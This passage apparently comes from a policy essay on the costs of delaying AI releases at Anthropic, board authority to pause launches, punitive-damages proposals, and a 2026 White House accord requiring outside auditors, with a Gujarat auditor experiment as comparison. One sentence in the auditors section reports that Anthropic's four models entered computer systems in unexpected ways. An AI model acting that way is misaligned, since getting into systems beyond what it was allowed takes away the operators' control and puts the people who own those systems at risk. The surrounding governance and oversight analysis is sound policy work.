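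Suppose a delayed release costs Anthropic 25% of its revenue for one quarter, because some customers leave but most keep using its older models. Suppose also that salaries and other cash costs total $5 billion, and that the delay doesn't reduce any of them.

| Share of revenue lost | Revenue lost | Cash used in 90 days | Share of the $146.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.4 billion | 4% |
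| 25% | $4.3 billion | $9.7 billion | 7% |
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $13.9 billion | 9% |
| 100% | $17.0 billion | $22.4 billion | 15% |

The first row shows a shortfall even without a delay because the example holds revenue at its third-quarter level while computing bills grow. Anthropic must pay those bills whether or not it waits, so the delay costs only the lost revenue. Even if the company sold nothing for 90 days, it would use less than a sixth of the money it had before it listed.

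A longer pause would be harder. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments comes from agreements that are conditional or that it may be able to end, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). One contract, for $1.25 billion a month of SpaceX's computing power, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. That notice period would last as long as a 90-day delay. Mills adds that missing some payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements.

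A fall in the share price may matter more than the lost revenue. If investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind and its shares fell by 5%, shareholders would lose $80 billion, almost 19 times the lost revenue in the second row. Anthropic has the cash to wait, but any managers and employees who owned shares would still lose money.

### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma proposes that boards give someone the authority to pause a release, set aside money for the delay, and punish managers who bypass the rules. Anyone who overrules a pause should have to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't wait until afterwards to explain.

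Morton Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger but had no power to stop it. Studies of airlines and workplace injuries suggest that money helps safety, though Boeing had plenty and still made serious mistakes. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries where injuries cost employers more. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that the people who test an AI model shouldn't earn a bonus for releasing it on time.

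Compulsory insurance or bonds could make a company take account of harm it would otherwise not have to pay for. When Texas required bonds from oil producers, small firms became more careful. But a bond that covered an AI catastrophe would be larger than any insurer could provide, and insurers can't yet judge which developers are careful.

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests charging companies for the disasters they risked causing. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage, and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the same failure would have done $10 trillion of damage. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, which is $10 trillion multiplied by that chance. A large company could pay $1 billion but not $10 trillion. However, the court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance,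 which would be difficult. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and these would be 100 times the actual harm.

### The outside auditors

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models. The announcement set deadlines for a voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. By December 31 they must also form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as Anthropic's four models did.

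Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). When the companies signed the accord, the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

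An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who hires an auditor. Factories there chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and have other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they checked then polluted less.

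The six AI companies will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. Auditing a model is also harder than auditing a factory, since auditors can't measure a model's safety as directly as smoke from a chimney. The government could copy the Gujarat reforms by choosing the auditors itself, paying them from a fund that all six companies pay into, and sending a second team to repeat some of their tests.
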